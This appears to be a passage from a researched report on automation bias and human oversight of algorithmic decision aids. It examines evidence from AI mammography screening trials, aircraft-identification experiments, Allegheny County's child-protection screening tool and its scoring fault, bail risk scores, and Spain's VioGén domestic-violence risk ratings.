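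The same people read the same scans both ways, so the false marks very probably caused the change among the inexperienced readers. The result for the very experienced readers is encouraging but comes from three people. It shows that a specialist can dismiss a false flag, at least when the scan contains everything needed to judge it.

### A large trial in Sweden

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that can show whether an aid makes screening better or worse. The tests above cannot show this, because the researchers chose how often the aid would fail. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score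 that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest in each group were "interval cancers", found within about two years of a normal result. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a normal result, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

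The gain was somewhat less simple than the two percentages suggest. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Together with the detection rates, these counts imply that screening found about 338 of 420 cancers with AI and about 262 of 355 without it. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, and the fall of 11 could easily be due to chance. Without AI, many of the additional 76 would probably have surfaced at a later screening round, or perhaps never. Finding such cancers earlier is often valuable, but it doesn't reduce the number that surface between screenings.

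Still, the trial is strong evidence that specialists can do better with a good tool than without one, under real working conditions and at much lower cost. The specialists must have dismissed many false marks, because false alarms would presumably have risen if they had recalled every woman with a mark. The trial is weaker evidence about how well they corrected the tool. The software both marked the images and determined how many people would look at them, and the totals don't separate these two effects or show what happened to the cancers that the software failed to mark.

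### How an aid can help on average and still mislead

The Swedish gain and the losses that Alberdi and colleagues found in 2004 are compatible. Suppose 1,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and the aid marks 850 of the cancers and misses 150. The table uses the 2004 detection rates of 46% and 21% for the unmarked cancers. The rates for the marked cancers are invented to bring the totals close to the Swedish ones.

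| | Cancers the aid marks (850) | Cancers the aid misses (150) | All cancers (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone find | 672 (79%) | 69 (46%) | 741 (74%) |
| Specialists with the aid find | 765 (90%) | 32 (21%) | 797 (80%) |

The aid leads to 56 more detections overall, but specialists miss cancers in 37 women that they would have found without it. An evaluation that reported only the last column would correctly show that screening had improved, but it would leave out those 37 women.

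Whether the total rises depends on how often the aid is right. Let *a* be the share of cancers that it marks, *g* the gain in detection on those, and *l* the loss on the others. The aid helps on average if *a* × *g* is greater than (1 − *a*) × *l*. With *a* at 85% and *l* at 25 percentage points, any gain above 4.4 points is enough. If the aid marks only half of the cancers, the gain would have to exceed 25 points. That is roughly why the tool in the 2004 test, with its unusually large share of failures, lowered the overall result. (The real threshold there was a little lower, because misplaced marks did less harm than missing ones.)

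Something similar has happened with commission errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology experiment in which an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Because overall results can improve even when people follow wrong suggestions, an agency that wants to know whether its officers can correct the tool has to look separately at the cases the tool got wrong.

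### Alerts on scans already read as normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes an AI system used in German screening centres, with an alert very like the red banner in the child-protection office. If a radiologist reads a scan as normal but the software classifies it as highly suspicious, the alert prompts the radiologist to look again. This happened on 3,959 scans, about 1.5% of those read with AI. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts and dismissed the other 2,882 (73%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

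So professionals can ignore flags of this kind, and in this programme they usually did. Conditions were favourable, because the evidence was the scan on the screen, a second look took little time, and a second radiologist would normally read the same scan. By contrast, the child-protection officer had to work out from old records whether a half-brother still lived in the house, and nobody else was due to look at the file.

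It's less clear whether the radiologists dismissed the right alerts. About one in five accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, which suggests accepting them was worthwhile, but the figures don't include any cancers among the 2,882 dismissed alerts. The radiologists also chose which scans to read with AI, so this was not a randomised experiment.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial by Swedish researchers in which no single radiologist could dismiss an AI flag. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan above a set risk score went to a joint meeting, even if both had passed it. This worked better than ordinary double reading.

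### Civil servants and advice about teachers

Pilots and radiologists judge physical facts, while public officials more often judge people and may have opinions about the groups those people belong to. Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for automation bias and selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what one already believes and discounting it otherwise.

Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction of the teachers' performance, which contradicted other evidence they received. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 members of the public did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 members of the public, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined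 to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the prediction made no significant difference to this tendency.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They too gave the algorithm no more weight than the expert, but they did not show selective adherence. The researchers think this may be because the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly on the basis of a discriminatory risk algorithm. The scandal may have made civil servants unusually alert to bias. They may also differ from the public, and one experiment can't show which explanation is right.

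The Dutch experiments compared advice from an algorithm with advice from an expert, so they don't show that officials are free of automation bias, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of this. If participants gave both sources too much weight, the experiments would still find no difference. They also didn't measure how a red banner on an officer's screen changes her decision compared with no banner, which is the effect that matters in her case.

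Selective adherence among officers would be a serious problem for human oversight, even if it is no worse for algorithms than for other advice. An officer might dismiss false flags on families that resemble her own but obey equally false flags on minority families. Her total number of overrides could look normal, so the agency would find the problem only by comparing her overrides across groups. Families would be treated unequally even if the tool had the same error rate for every group.

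### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment on a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

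In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their first answer. The instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, or as still undergoing testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right, so it was wrong about half the time, though participants weren't told this.

Participants' willingness to change their answers after advice from the algorithm rose and then fell with their knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least had a 20% chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this by a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they understand. An officer who has taken a half-day course on AI might be at this peak, although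 the researchers compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from the AI, compared with about 18% for those with a perfect score. The most skilled participants switched about 20% of the time when the algorithm was described as tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing. The description generally had much less effect on participants with little trust in AI.

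Switching to follow correct advice is not automation bias, so Horowitz and Kahn also checked whether switching improved people's answers. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those who knew little about AI improved their answer in about half of their switches, no better than chance. The share rose to nearly 70% for those who knew the most. This result is more useful than the switching rates because it suggests that knowledge of AI may help people choose which advice to take, not only how much.

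### West Point cadets

Future army officers have more reason to care about aircraft than survey participants do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in about 8% of rounds and the young members of the public in about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether it was an AI or a human made little difference to them. The adviser's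 level of testing made little difference to the public.

This is good news about the cadets, but it is hard to say what caused it. The researchers point to military education and West Point's teaching on AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove the connection. The cadets were volunteers who received a small amount of course credit, and they took the survey three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a tested system. Adjusting for practice scores only partly accounts for this difference in skill, since five rounds are a crude measure.

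The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved the AI, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The published count is 516, so it seems to include almost every such round, even those in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI and keeping it wasn't a rejection of advice.

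The figures for wrong advice have a similar weakness, but accounting for it would favour the cadets. Only participants whose first answer was right could be misled. Cadets' first answers were right more often than the public's, so they probably had more opportunities to be misled, yet they changed to a wrong answer less often.

### Why the results differ

The effort needed to find contrary evidence probably explains a good deal. The students had to keep watching the gauges to notice that the aid had missed something, and many stopped. The Dutch participants received the conflicting evidence together with the prediction. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, in the work of Skitka and colleagues, people who believed that computers decide better than humans were much more likely to obey a wrong recommendation when all the information was easy to see. When the information took effort to find,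 that belief mattered less than how vigilant people were. Telling officers that the tool makes mistakes might therefore help when the error is obvious from the first page of the file, but do little when it only appears on page forty.

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis, and when people don't get feedback on each decision. The pilots received an instruction about a particular engine. A mark on a mammogram only shows where to look, and the specialist decides what is there. An agency's banner could support analysis by listing the earlier reports, or recommend an action by displaying "visit recommended".

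Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. If a tool is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and people follow half of the wrong outputs, they make 15 errors. If a better tool is wrong in 2 of 100 cases and people follow both wrong outputs, they make 2 errors. The better tool is preferable, but its users no longer correct any of its errors. An agency using it could truthfully report that its results had improved, but it would be wrong to say that its officers provide a safeguard.

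Experience helped the radiologists, but Jovchevski and colleagues mention that Mosier and colleagues found experienced pilots more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. One possible explanation is that experience improves people's skill, as when a radiologist with twenty years of practice knows what a harmless artery looks like, but can also increase their trust in the automation. Pilots with thousands of hours know that it almost never fails, which gives them good reason to stop checking it. Similarly, long service in a public agency could make an officer better at judging families but less likely to look at the ones without a flag.

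*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a paper on child-welfare screening, reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance, and that accountability to other people can reduce it. The aircraft experiment fits the claim about complexity, since participants switched more often in the harder rounds. The pilot experiment suggests that the evidence on accountability is mixed.

The stakes can't explain much of the difference in any simple way. Pilots in a simulator faced no danger, yet almost all of them obeyed the false fire warning, while German radiologists with real patients dismissed most of their alerts. The two groups had different ideas of how much harm a wrong dismissal would do and how likely the alert was to be right. Fire warnings are rare and usually true, whereas screening alerts are routine and usually false. The flags officers see in most agencies will be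 more like screening alerts.

### What experiments leave out

The cases an officer is looking for are usually much rarer in real work than in experiments. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, to study how such a high share affects radiologists. In the Swedish trial, fewer than 1 in 100 women had cancer. People who expect to find something in every second case will search harder than people who have just seen 200 normal ones in a row. Experiments may therefore understate how easily an officer overlooks an unflagged case.

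The experiments also tend to be short. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, while German radiologists may read hundreds of images a week. Even over the 50 cases in the BI-RADS experiment, radiologists came to spend less time on each mammogram. They may only have been getting used to the software, but nobody can tell from 50 cases how they would have worked after 5,000. Over months of use, officers could learn which flags tend to be wrong, provided they find out how the cases ended. A child-protection officer usually learns the result of a visit they order, but may hear nothing more about a file they close.

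Many experiments can't detect omission errors. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice couldn't revise their first answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the absence of a warning reassured them. The studies of gauges and unmarked cancers suggest that a missing warning can be at least as misleading as a false alarm, but they involved students and older software. There is much less experimental evidence on unflagged cases than on flagged ones.

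Participants also don't risk their careers. Cadets could earn at most 0.1% of the points in a course, and they earned it for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could instruct military staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the organisation would then be at fault. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. A cadet who can spot a wrong answer in ten seconds might still accept it if procedure requires it or if a colonel has already accepted it.

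## Field data on overrides by child-protection screeners and judges

From August 2016 to February 2019, child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sometimes saw wrong risk scores because of a software fault. They didn't know about the fault, and they were deciding about real families, with ordinary caseloads and supervisors. Researchers later worked out what many of the scores should have been, which let them check, without the usual experiment, whether officers depart from a tool more often when it is wrong.

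### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The tool scores reports to the county's child-protection hotline. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse, but the county can choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, parental drug use and other risks. These discretionary reports made up 79% of the total in 2017, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019).

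A call screener talks to the caller, looks up the family in county databases and then runs the tool. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the decision. Before the tool launched, collecting the information and writing it up took 25 to 35 minutes on average, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned.

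In the first version, one statistical model predicted whether each child would be removed from home, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again. The software converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener only the highest score across all the children and both models. A family with four children therefore had eight chances of a high score.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains in an April 2024 research summary that later versions of its screening tool stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse. The tool now estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. The county still uses it, and the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood of harm.

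During the years of the fault, a removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, a screener could still close the case with a supervisor's approval. By 2024 the county had two defaults. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it preselects closure. In both cases the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of a number. Supervisors may override either default, and the department reports that they regularly do.

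The investigators who visit families never see the score. This helps researchers, because a high score can't directly influence what an investigator concludes.

### What changed after the launch

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, compares decisions from the 19 months before the launch with those from the 17 months after. The share of discretionary reports that staff investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many as it has the resources for. But staff changed which reports they investigated. Among reports with a correctly calculated removal score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

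The same researchers published a new version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* in 2022, with a different sample and different regression models. Before the launch, staff in this sample investigated 65% of the reports above the threshold and 61% of the rest. Afterwards they investigated 77% and 49%. Because the number of investigations was roughly fixed, investigating more flagged reports meant investigating fewer of the others.

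The flag seems to have changed decisions more than the score did. After the researchers accounted for allegation type, month and individual screener, scores and decisions were no more strongly linked overall than before the launch, although there were signs of an effect among high scores. But the odds of investigation for reports above the mandatory threshold roughly tripled relative to other reports. Staff could weigh the score as they liked, but they needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged case.

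The new choices look somewhat better than the old ones. The share of investigations that led the county to offer services rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that reopened an earlier case rose from 11% to 16%.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, whose evaluation the county also commissioned, compared about 31,000 children before the launch with 34,000 after it. They counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a closure as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time. By these measures, investigations became more accurate, though part of the gain faded, and closures may have become slightly less accurate. Most of that decline was among children aged four to six. The county had just stopped requiring a home assessment for that age group, so the tool may not have caused the decline. The evaluation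 also found no significant change in how consistent 11 regular screeners were with one another, but it had little statistical power to detect one.

### How staff handled the wrong scores

The main problem was that the software looked up families' records and wrongly got back zeros. A parent with three earlier reports and a criminal record could appear to have neither, so most of the wrong scores were too low. Screeners could still see the correct records in the databases they searched themselves.

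This created a natural experiment, in which an accident does the experimenter's work. Suppose two reports both show a score of 13, but one of them should show 18 and has lost points because of missing records. Staff who simply followed the screen would investigate both kinds of report equally often. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they didn't:

| Reports after the launch | Share investigated |
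|---|---|
| Shown a score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15, all others | about 30% |
| Shown a mandatory flag, all | 66% |
| Shown a mandatory flag by mistake | 57% |

The first two rows show encouraging results on omission errors. Staff were about twice as likely to investigate a report if the tool had underrated it. They investigated reports that should have had a mandatory flag as often as reports that had one, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. They apparently chose well, since more than half of the underrated reports they investigated in the 11–15 range led to services, compared with 15% of the others.

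Staff did less well at avoiding commission errors. They overrode mistaken mandatory flags more often (43%) than mandatory flags overall (34%), but they still followed most of the mistaken ones. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a flag counts as mistaken here even if the correct score was 17.

The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes this as a slight tendency towards automation bias. In the paper's regression, a mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation. When staff investigated, the odds that the case led to services or reopened an earlier one were only about a quarter as high. Both estimates are imprecise, and neither meets the paper's strict threshold for statistical significance. If they are roughly right, mistaken flags led to some visits to families who didn't need them.

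The researchers acknowledge that the fault did not affect reports at random. It could erase only records that existed, so it presumably affected families with long histories most, and staff may have investigated those families for reasons unrelated to the score. The regression suggests this. Among reports with the same correct score, those displayed with too low a score had about 70% higher odds of investigation than those displayed correctly. If staff had only corrected for the error, the odds would have been equal.

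The omission result could also have occurred because screeners ignored the scores rather than checked them. A screener who made up her mind before running the tool and then ignored the score would investigate families the tool had scored too low without noticing the error. In a Hornby Zeller Associates survey, three screeners who didn't use the score in their recommendations said they had already formed a view by the time they saw it. Ignoring the score protects children from the tool's errors just as well as checking it for mistakes.

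These comparisons treat the correctly calculated score as the right answer. They test whether staff compensate when the software loses information that they can look up themselves. A model that has the right records but weights them wrongly would be harder to catch, because staff would see no conflicting information on their other screens.

### Experience and race

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff could compensate for wrong scores only because they had learned the job without the tool. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined this using data on 28,736 reports and 76 screeners. Eleven of the screeners had worked there before and after the tool's launch, 16 were regular staff who had started after it, and 49 were temporary or occasional workers.

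The newer regular staff followed the score a little more closely than the veterans did. Each additional point on the 1-to-20 scale raised their chance of recommending an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for veterans. Over the whole scale, that is 21 percentage points for the newer staff and 15 for the veterans. But all three groups reacted almost identically when a score without a mandatory flag was too low. They investigated these reports about 14 or 15 percentage points more often than reports that correctly showed the same score.

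The newer staff in Allegheny worked in the same room as the veterans and could ask them about a strange score. The study therefore can't show how well a team would do if none of its members had ever worked without the tool, a situation an agency may face once its veterans retire.

Scores that were too high had much less effect. Staff investigated reports with these scores only about 4 percentage points less often than reports for which the same score was correct. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overestimates may be harder to recognise, and that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating needlessly. The second explanation fits the theory that officers expect more blame for a miss than for a false alarm.

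The fault also distorted comparisons by race. While it lasted, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same displayed score. The gap nearly disappeared once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the fault, which had understated scores more often for Black children and overstated them more often for white children. An agency comparing override rates by race at the time would have suspected its staff of bias, although they were largely compensating for the software's errors.

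After the repair there was a gap of 5.5 points, which disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the allegations and other details of each report. That doesn't rule out unfairness, because people may be quicker to report Black families or to make certain allegations about them.

Staff also seem to have reduced racial disparities that the tool alone would have produced. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by researchers who studied the same office, gives an example of how this could happen. One worker looked at criminal and medical records only for evidence of drug abuse, and considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant.

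The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, however, credits the tool, citing a study in which the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children in the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the launch. Both claims could be true, because the first comparison is with the tool working alone and the second is with staff working without it. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found no significant change in racial disparities after the launch, so the tool's benefit is less certain.

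### How screeners disagree, and what discourages them

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The staff described overriding scores because of specific facts. In one case, the score seemed to be high mainly because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact. In another, the score was low, but the caller was worried about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and staff decided to investigate.

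Screeners were also wary of high scores for families with many earlier reports. Separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a dispute, and every call can raise the score. A screener who has spoken to both parents may recognise this pattern, which the tool counts only as more reports.

Most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked, even after years of using it. The county told them little because it feared that they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work out how the tool behaved, sometimes by betting on the next score. This may have taught them to recognise a surprising score, but they still couldn't tell from it whether the cause was a fault, a forgotten record or a real danger.

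Some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. The department reports all this in its own summary of the interviews, which makes it more credible because an agency has little reason to exaggerate such complaints. Kawakami and colleagues treat these pressures as separate from trust in the tool. A screener may think a score is wrong and follow it anyway, like the officer who ordered a visit she thought unnecessary. Interviews with 13 people can't establish how often this happens.

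In early 2017, while the fault was present, Hornby Zeller Associates asked 18 screeners how often they saw a score that seemed inaccurate. Thirteen answered "occasionally", and two said more often. Nine said they told a supervisor when it happened, and one contacted the technology staff. The fault lasted about two more years. Nobody knows how many of the suspicious scores it caused, but staff can evidently override errors one at a time without the agency discovering what the errors have in common.

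### Judges and risk scores

Judges can generally depart from a risk score without a supervisor's approval, and many do. Before American courts began using scores to decide whom to jail before trial, simulations suggested that the scores could sharply reduce the number of people in jail. Studies of courts that adopted them, including one by Stevenson and Doleac, rarely found such reductions. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, researchers attribute this largely to how much judges differ in following the recommendations.

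People who can override a score don't necessarily do it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Overrides can also be unfair. Cheng and Chouldechova describe an early version of Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where Black and white defendants with the same risk level received the same recommendation, yet racial disparities grew among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges in whiter counties were more willing to follow the recommendation to release low-risk defendants. For moderate-risk defendants, the default was a bond that required no money, and judges overrode it more often if the defendant was Black.

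These results don't necessarily contradict the more encouraging ones from Allegheny, because the screeners and judges faced different tasks. The screeners were compensating for a score that was missing some of its data. The bail judges were trying to improve on a score that worked as intended, so they had to predict people's behaviour better than the algorithm did. Screeners might do no better than judges at that task.

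A study of sentencing in Maryland is a closer parallel to the fault in Allegheny. Officials in Maryland sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that judges tended to follow recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly lenient, but to discount recommendations that were too harsh. In Allegheny, by contrast, staff compensated well for scores that were too low and poorly for scores that were too high.

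So the judges resisted errors that were too harsh, and the screeners those that favoured inaction. Perhaps people notice a mistake more easily when it would lead to a decision they already dislike. If so, an officer who fears missing a dangerous case will be good at questioning an all-clear but bad at questioning a flag.

### What made overriding possible

Allegheny's screeners had information that did not come from the tool, because they had heard the caller and could read the family's records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this a key reason for the good results. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. A list of the inputs might have helped staff discover the fault, but they might also have relied on it instead of opening the original records.

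Staff could lose this advantage without any change to the software. In the Hornby Zeller Associates survey, just over 60% of screeners said they rarely or never searched the databases again after seeing a high score. Most said they had already done the search, but one said that "the score stands for what is pulled" by the tool. A screener who took that view from the start would have no independent information to compare with the score.

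Disagreeing with the tool was also a normal part of the job. The screener made a formal recommendation, and supervisors had the authority to accept it over the tool's. An officer who dismisses a flag doesn't stand out in an office that dismisses a third of them. Judges have even more independence, which may be why they feel free to override scores even when they shouldn't.

In most cases the score fell below the mandatory threshold and was only one consideration among several. Screeners rated the risk and the threat to the child's safety themselves, and the software locked these ratings once the screeners had seen the score. An early study cited by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services found that decisions followed the screeners' ratings more closely than the tool's score.

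The current rules set a default for more cases. The studies of the fault describe a default for high scores but none for low ones, so an underrated family got a low score but no default decision. Today the software may preselect closure for such a family if all its children are seven or older, and a supervisor has to override that to start an investigation. The mandatory flag affected decisions far more than the score did, and a closure default might too. The evidence that staff catch the cases the tool underrates may therefore no longer apply to these families.

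### Outcomes that nobody observes

An override is good or bad depending on what would have happened otherwise, and agencies often can't find that out. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 families. Staff investigate 660 of them, and 198 (30%) turn out to need services. They dismiss the other 340 flags. Whether they dismissed the right ones depends on how many of those 340 families also needed services:

| Share of dismissed families who needed services | Families missed | Quality of the overrides |
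|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | much better than chance |
| 30% | 102 | no better than chance |
| 45% | 153 | worse than chance |

The agency's records would look the same in all three rows. The agency can't assume that the dismissed families resemble the investigated ones, because staff chose whom to investigate. If staff chose well, the dismissed families are safer than average, but the agency is trying to find out whether they did choose well.

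Researchers use substitutes for a direct measure of danger, such as a second report within two months or an offer of services. A second report suggests that closing the first one may have been a mistake, but neighbours can report a harmless family twice, and a child can suffer for years without anyone calling. The offer of services is itself a decision by the county. Cheng and Chouldechova note that, without good data on maltreatment, they can't say whether closer agreement with the score makes decisions better or worse. For cases with an average score, veteran staff in their study were about 6 percentage points more likely to investigate than newer regular staff. The veterans may have been overcautious, or the newer staff may have been missing children in danger.

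Courts have the same problem with jailed defendants, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Researchers can therefore use court records to identify a judge's overrides that freed someone dangerous, but not those that jailed someone harmless.

Researchers can partly solve this if a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges then release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and how those people behave indicates what would have happened if the strict judges had released similar defendants. This works only for the kinds of defendants judges disagree about, because if every judge jails a certain kind, there are no released defendants to compare them with.

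In child protection, data are missing on the families whose flags were dismissed, because nobody visits them. The evidence from Allegheny is therefore stronger on whether staff can doubt an all-clear than on whether they dismiss the right flags. Researchers can show that staff were more likely to dismiss a flag when the software had miscalculated the score, but they mostly can't show what happened to the children.

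## Acceptance of low-risk ratings by Spanish police and Japanese child-protection staff

In Allegheny County, staff could investigate a family despite a low score, and they often did when the tool had underrated the risk. Spanish police use software to rate the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner, and the rating determines how much protection each woman gets. If an officer accepts a rating that is too low, the woman may get little more than follow-up phone calls, and the software will not alert the officer to the error.

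### How VioGén rates a case

Spain's interior ministry launched the system, called VioGén, in July 2007. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million assessments of about 831,500 women, an average of eight or nine each, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). This instruction contains the protocol police now follow.

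An officer interviews the woman and, where possible, the man, relatives and witnesses, then answers a fixed list of questions with yes, no or "not known". The woman never fills in the form herself, and the officer must complete it before she leaves the station. Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), a ministry manual for an earlier version, lists 35 questions about the history of violence, the man, the woman, any children and aggravating circumstances. One is whether she has told him in the past six months that she wants to leave, and the last is whether she thinks he could kill her.

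The software weighs the answers with a formula based on past cases and assigns a risk level. The 2020 version had five levels, from "not appreciated" (usually translated as "negligible") to extreme. A second formula, the H-scale, then checked all cases rated negligible, low or medium for signs that the man might kill the woman, and could raise their rating. The ministry evidently thought that the lower ratings needed checking, and it relied partly on this second formula to do it.

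Each risk level comes with set police measures. A 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, reports that women with higher ratings get regular patrols near their home, access to a shelter and monitoring of the man's movements. At the extreme level, police guard the woman around the clock. The rating also goes to the judge and the prosecutor, with an extra notice if the answers suggest the case could turn lethal.

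Police later reassess the case with a different form. If the rating is medium or higher, they must do so after the court has ruled on protective measures, and no more than 15 days after the first assessment. This deadline applies to low-rated cases only if the court imposes measures. If there is a new complaint or a breach of a court order, police start again with the first form. A mistaken low rating can therefore last longer than a mistaken high one if nobody brings the police new information.

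### Officers may raise a rating but not lower it

Under the current protocol, the officer makes the final decision and may disagree with the system, but only within the protocol's rules. Officers may raise the automatic rating if they see signs of danger that the questions don't cover and think the woman needs better protection. They can't lower it, and the 2020 manual had the same restriction.

So a Spanish officer can overrule a low rating but can't formally dismiss a high one, which is VioGén's equivalent of a flag. This makes sense if a missed attack is much worse than a needless patrol. It also means that a count of overrides can't include cases where an officer thought the rating was too high.

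Officers can get around the rule informally by changing their answers on the first form, which they can redo for up to 72 hours as information comes in. An officer who finds a rating exaggerated could change a doubtful "yes" to "no", and a worried colleague could do the opposite. The ministry allows the extra time so that officers can replace "not known" with facts, but if an officer used it to get the rating he wanted, the records would show no override.

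Raising a rating also creates work. The Times quotes a police union as saying that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. It also quotes a commander in Seville who receives about 20 new cases a day. In the invented child-protection office, following the tool meant ordering an extra visit. A Spanish officer who follows a low rating saves his unit a patrol and can point to the score if something goes wrong. Nobody is likely to blame him for raising the rating, but his colleagues will have to do the extra work.

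### The killing of Lobna Hemid

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband smashed a wooden shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid and beat her with a piece of it. She told the police that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer answered VioGén's 35 questions, and the system rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day. Seven weeks later he stabbed her to death and killed himself.

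Hemid's neighbours, who had heard her screams, told the Times that the police never interviewed them. Nobody had interviewed staff at her children's school either, though they had also seen signs of trouble. A police report notes that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home. The police haven't released the assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether some answers were wrong or whether the formula gave a low rating despite correct answers. If the answers were wrong, more scepticism about the software would have helped only if it had led the officer to go back and interview witnesses.

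The rating may also have done harm after that night. Hemid obtained a restraining order, but family and friends say that her husband largely ignored it and moved to within 500 metres of her home. Her brother-in-law says he asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". If he remembers correctly, the low rating discouraged a report that could have led to a new rating.

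Stefany González Escarraman's case is clearer evidence that an official relied on a rating. In 2016, after her husband had punched and choked her, police near Seville interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day she went to court with a swollen black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge, who was supposed to be a check on the police assessment, refused, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately.

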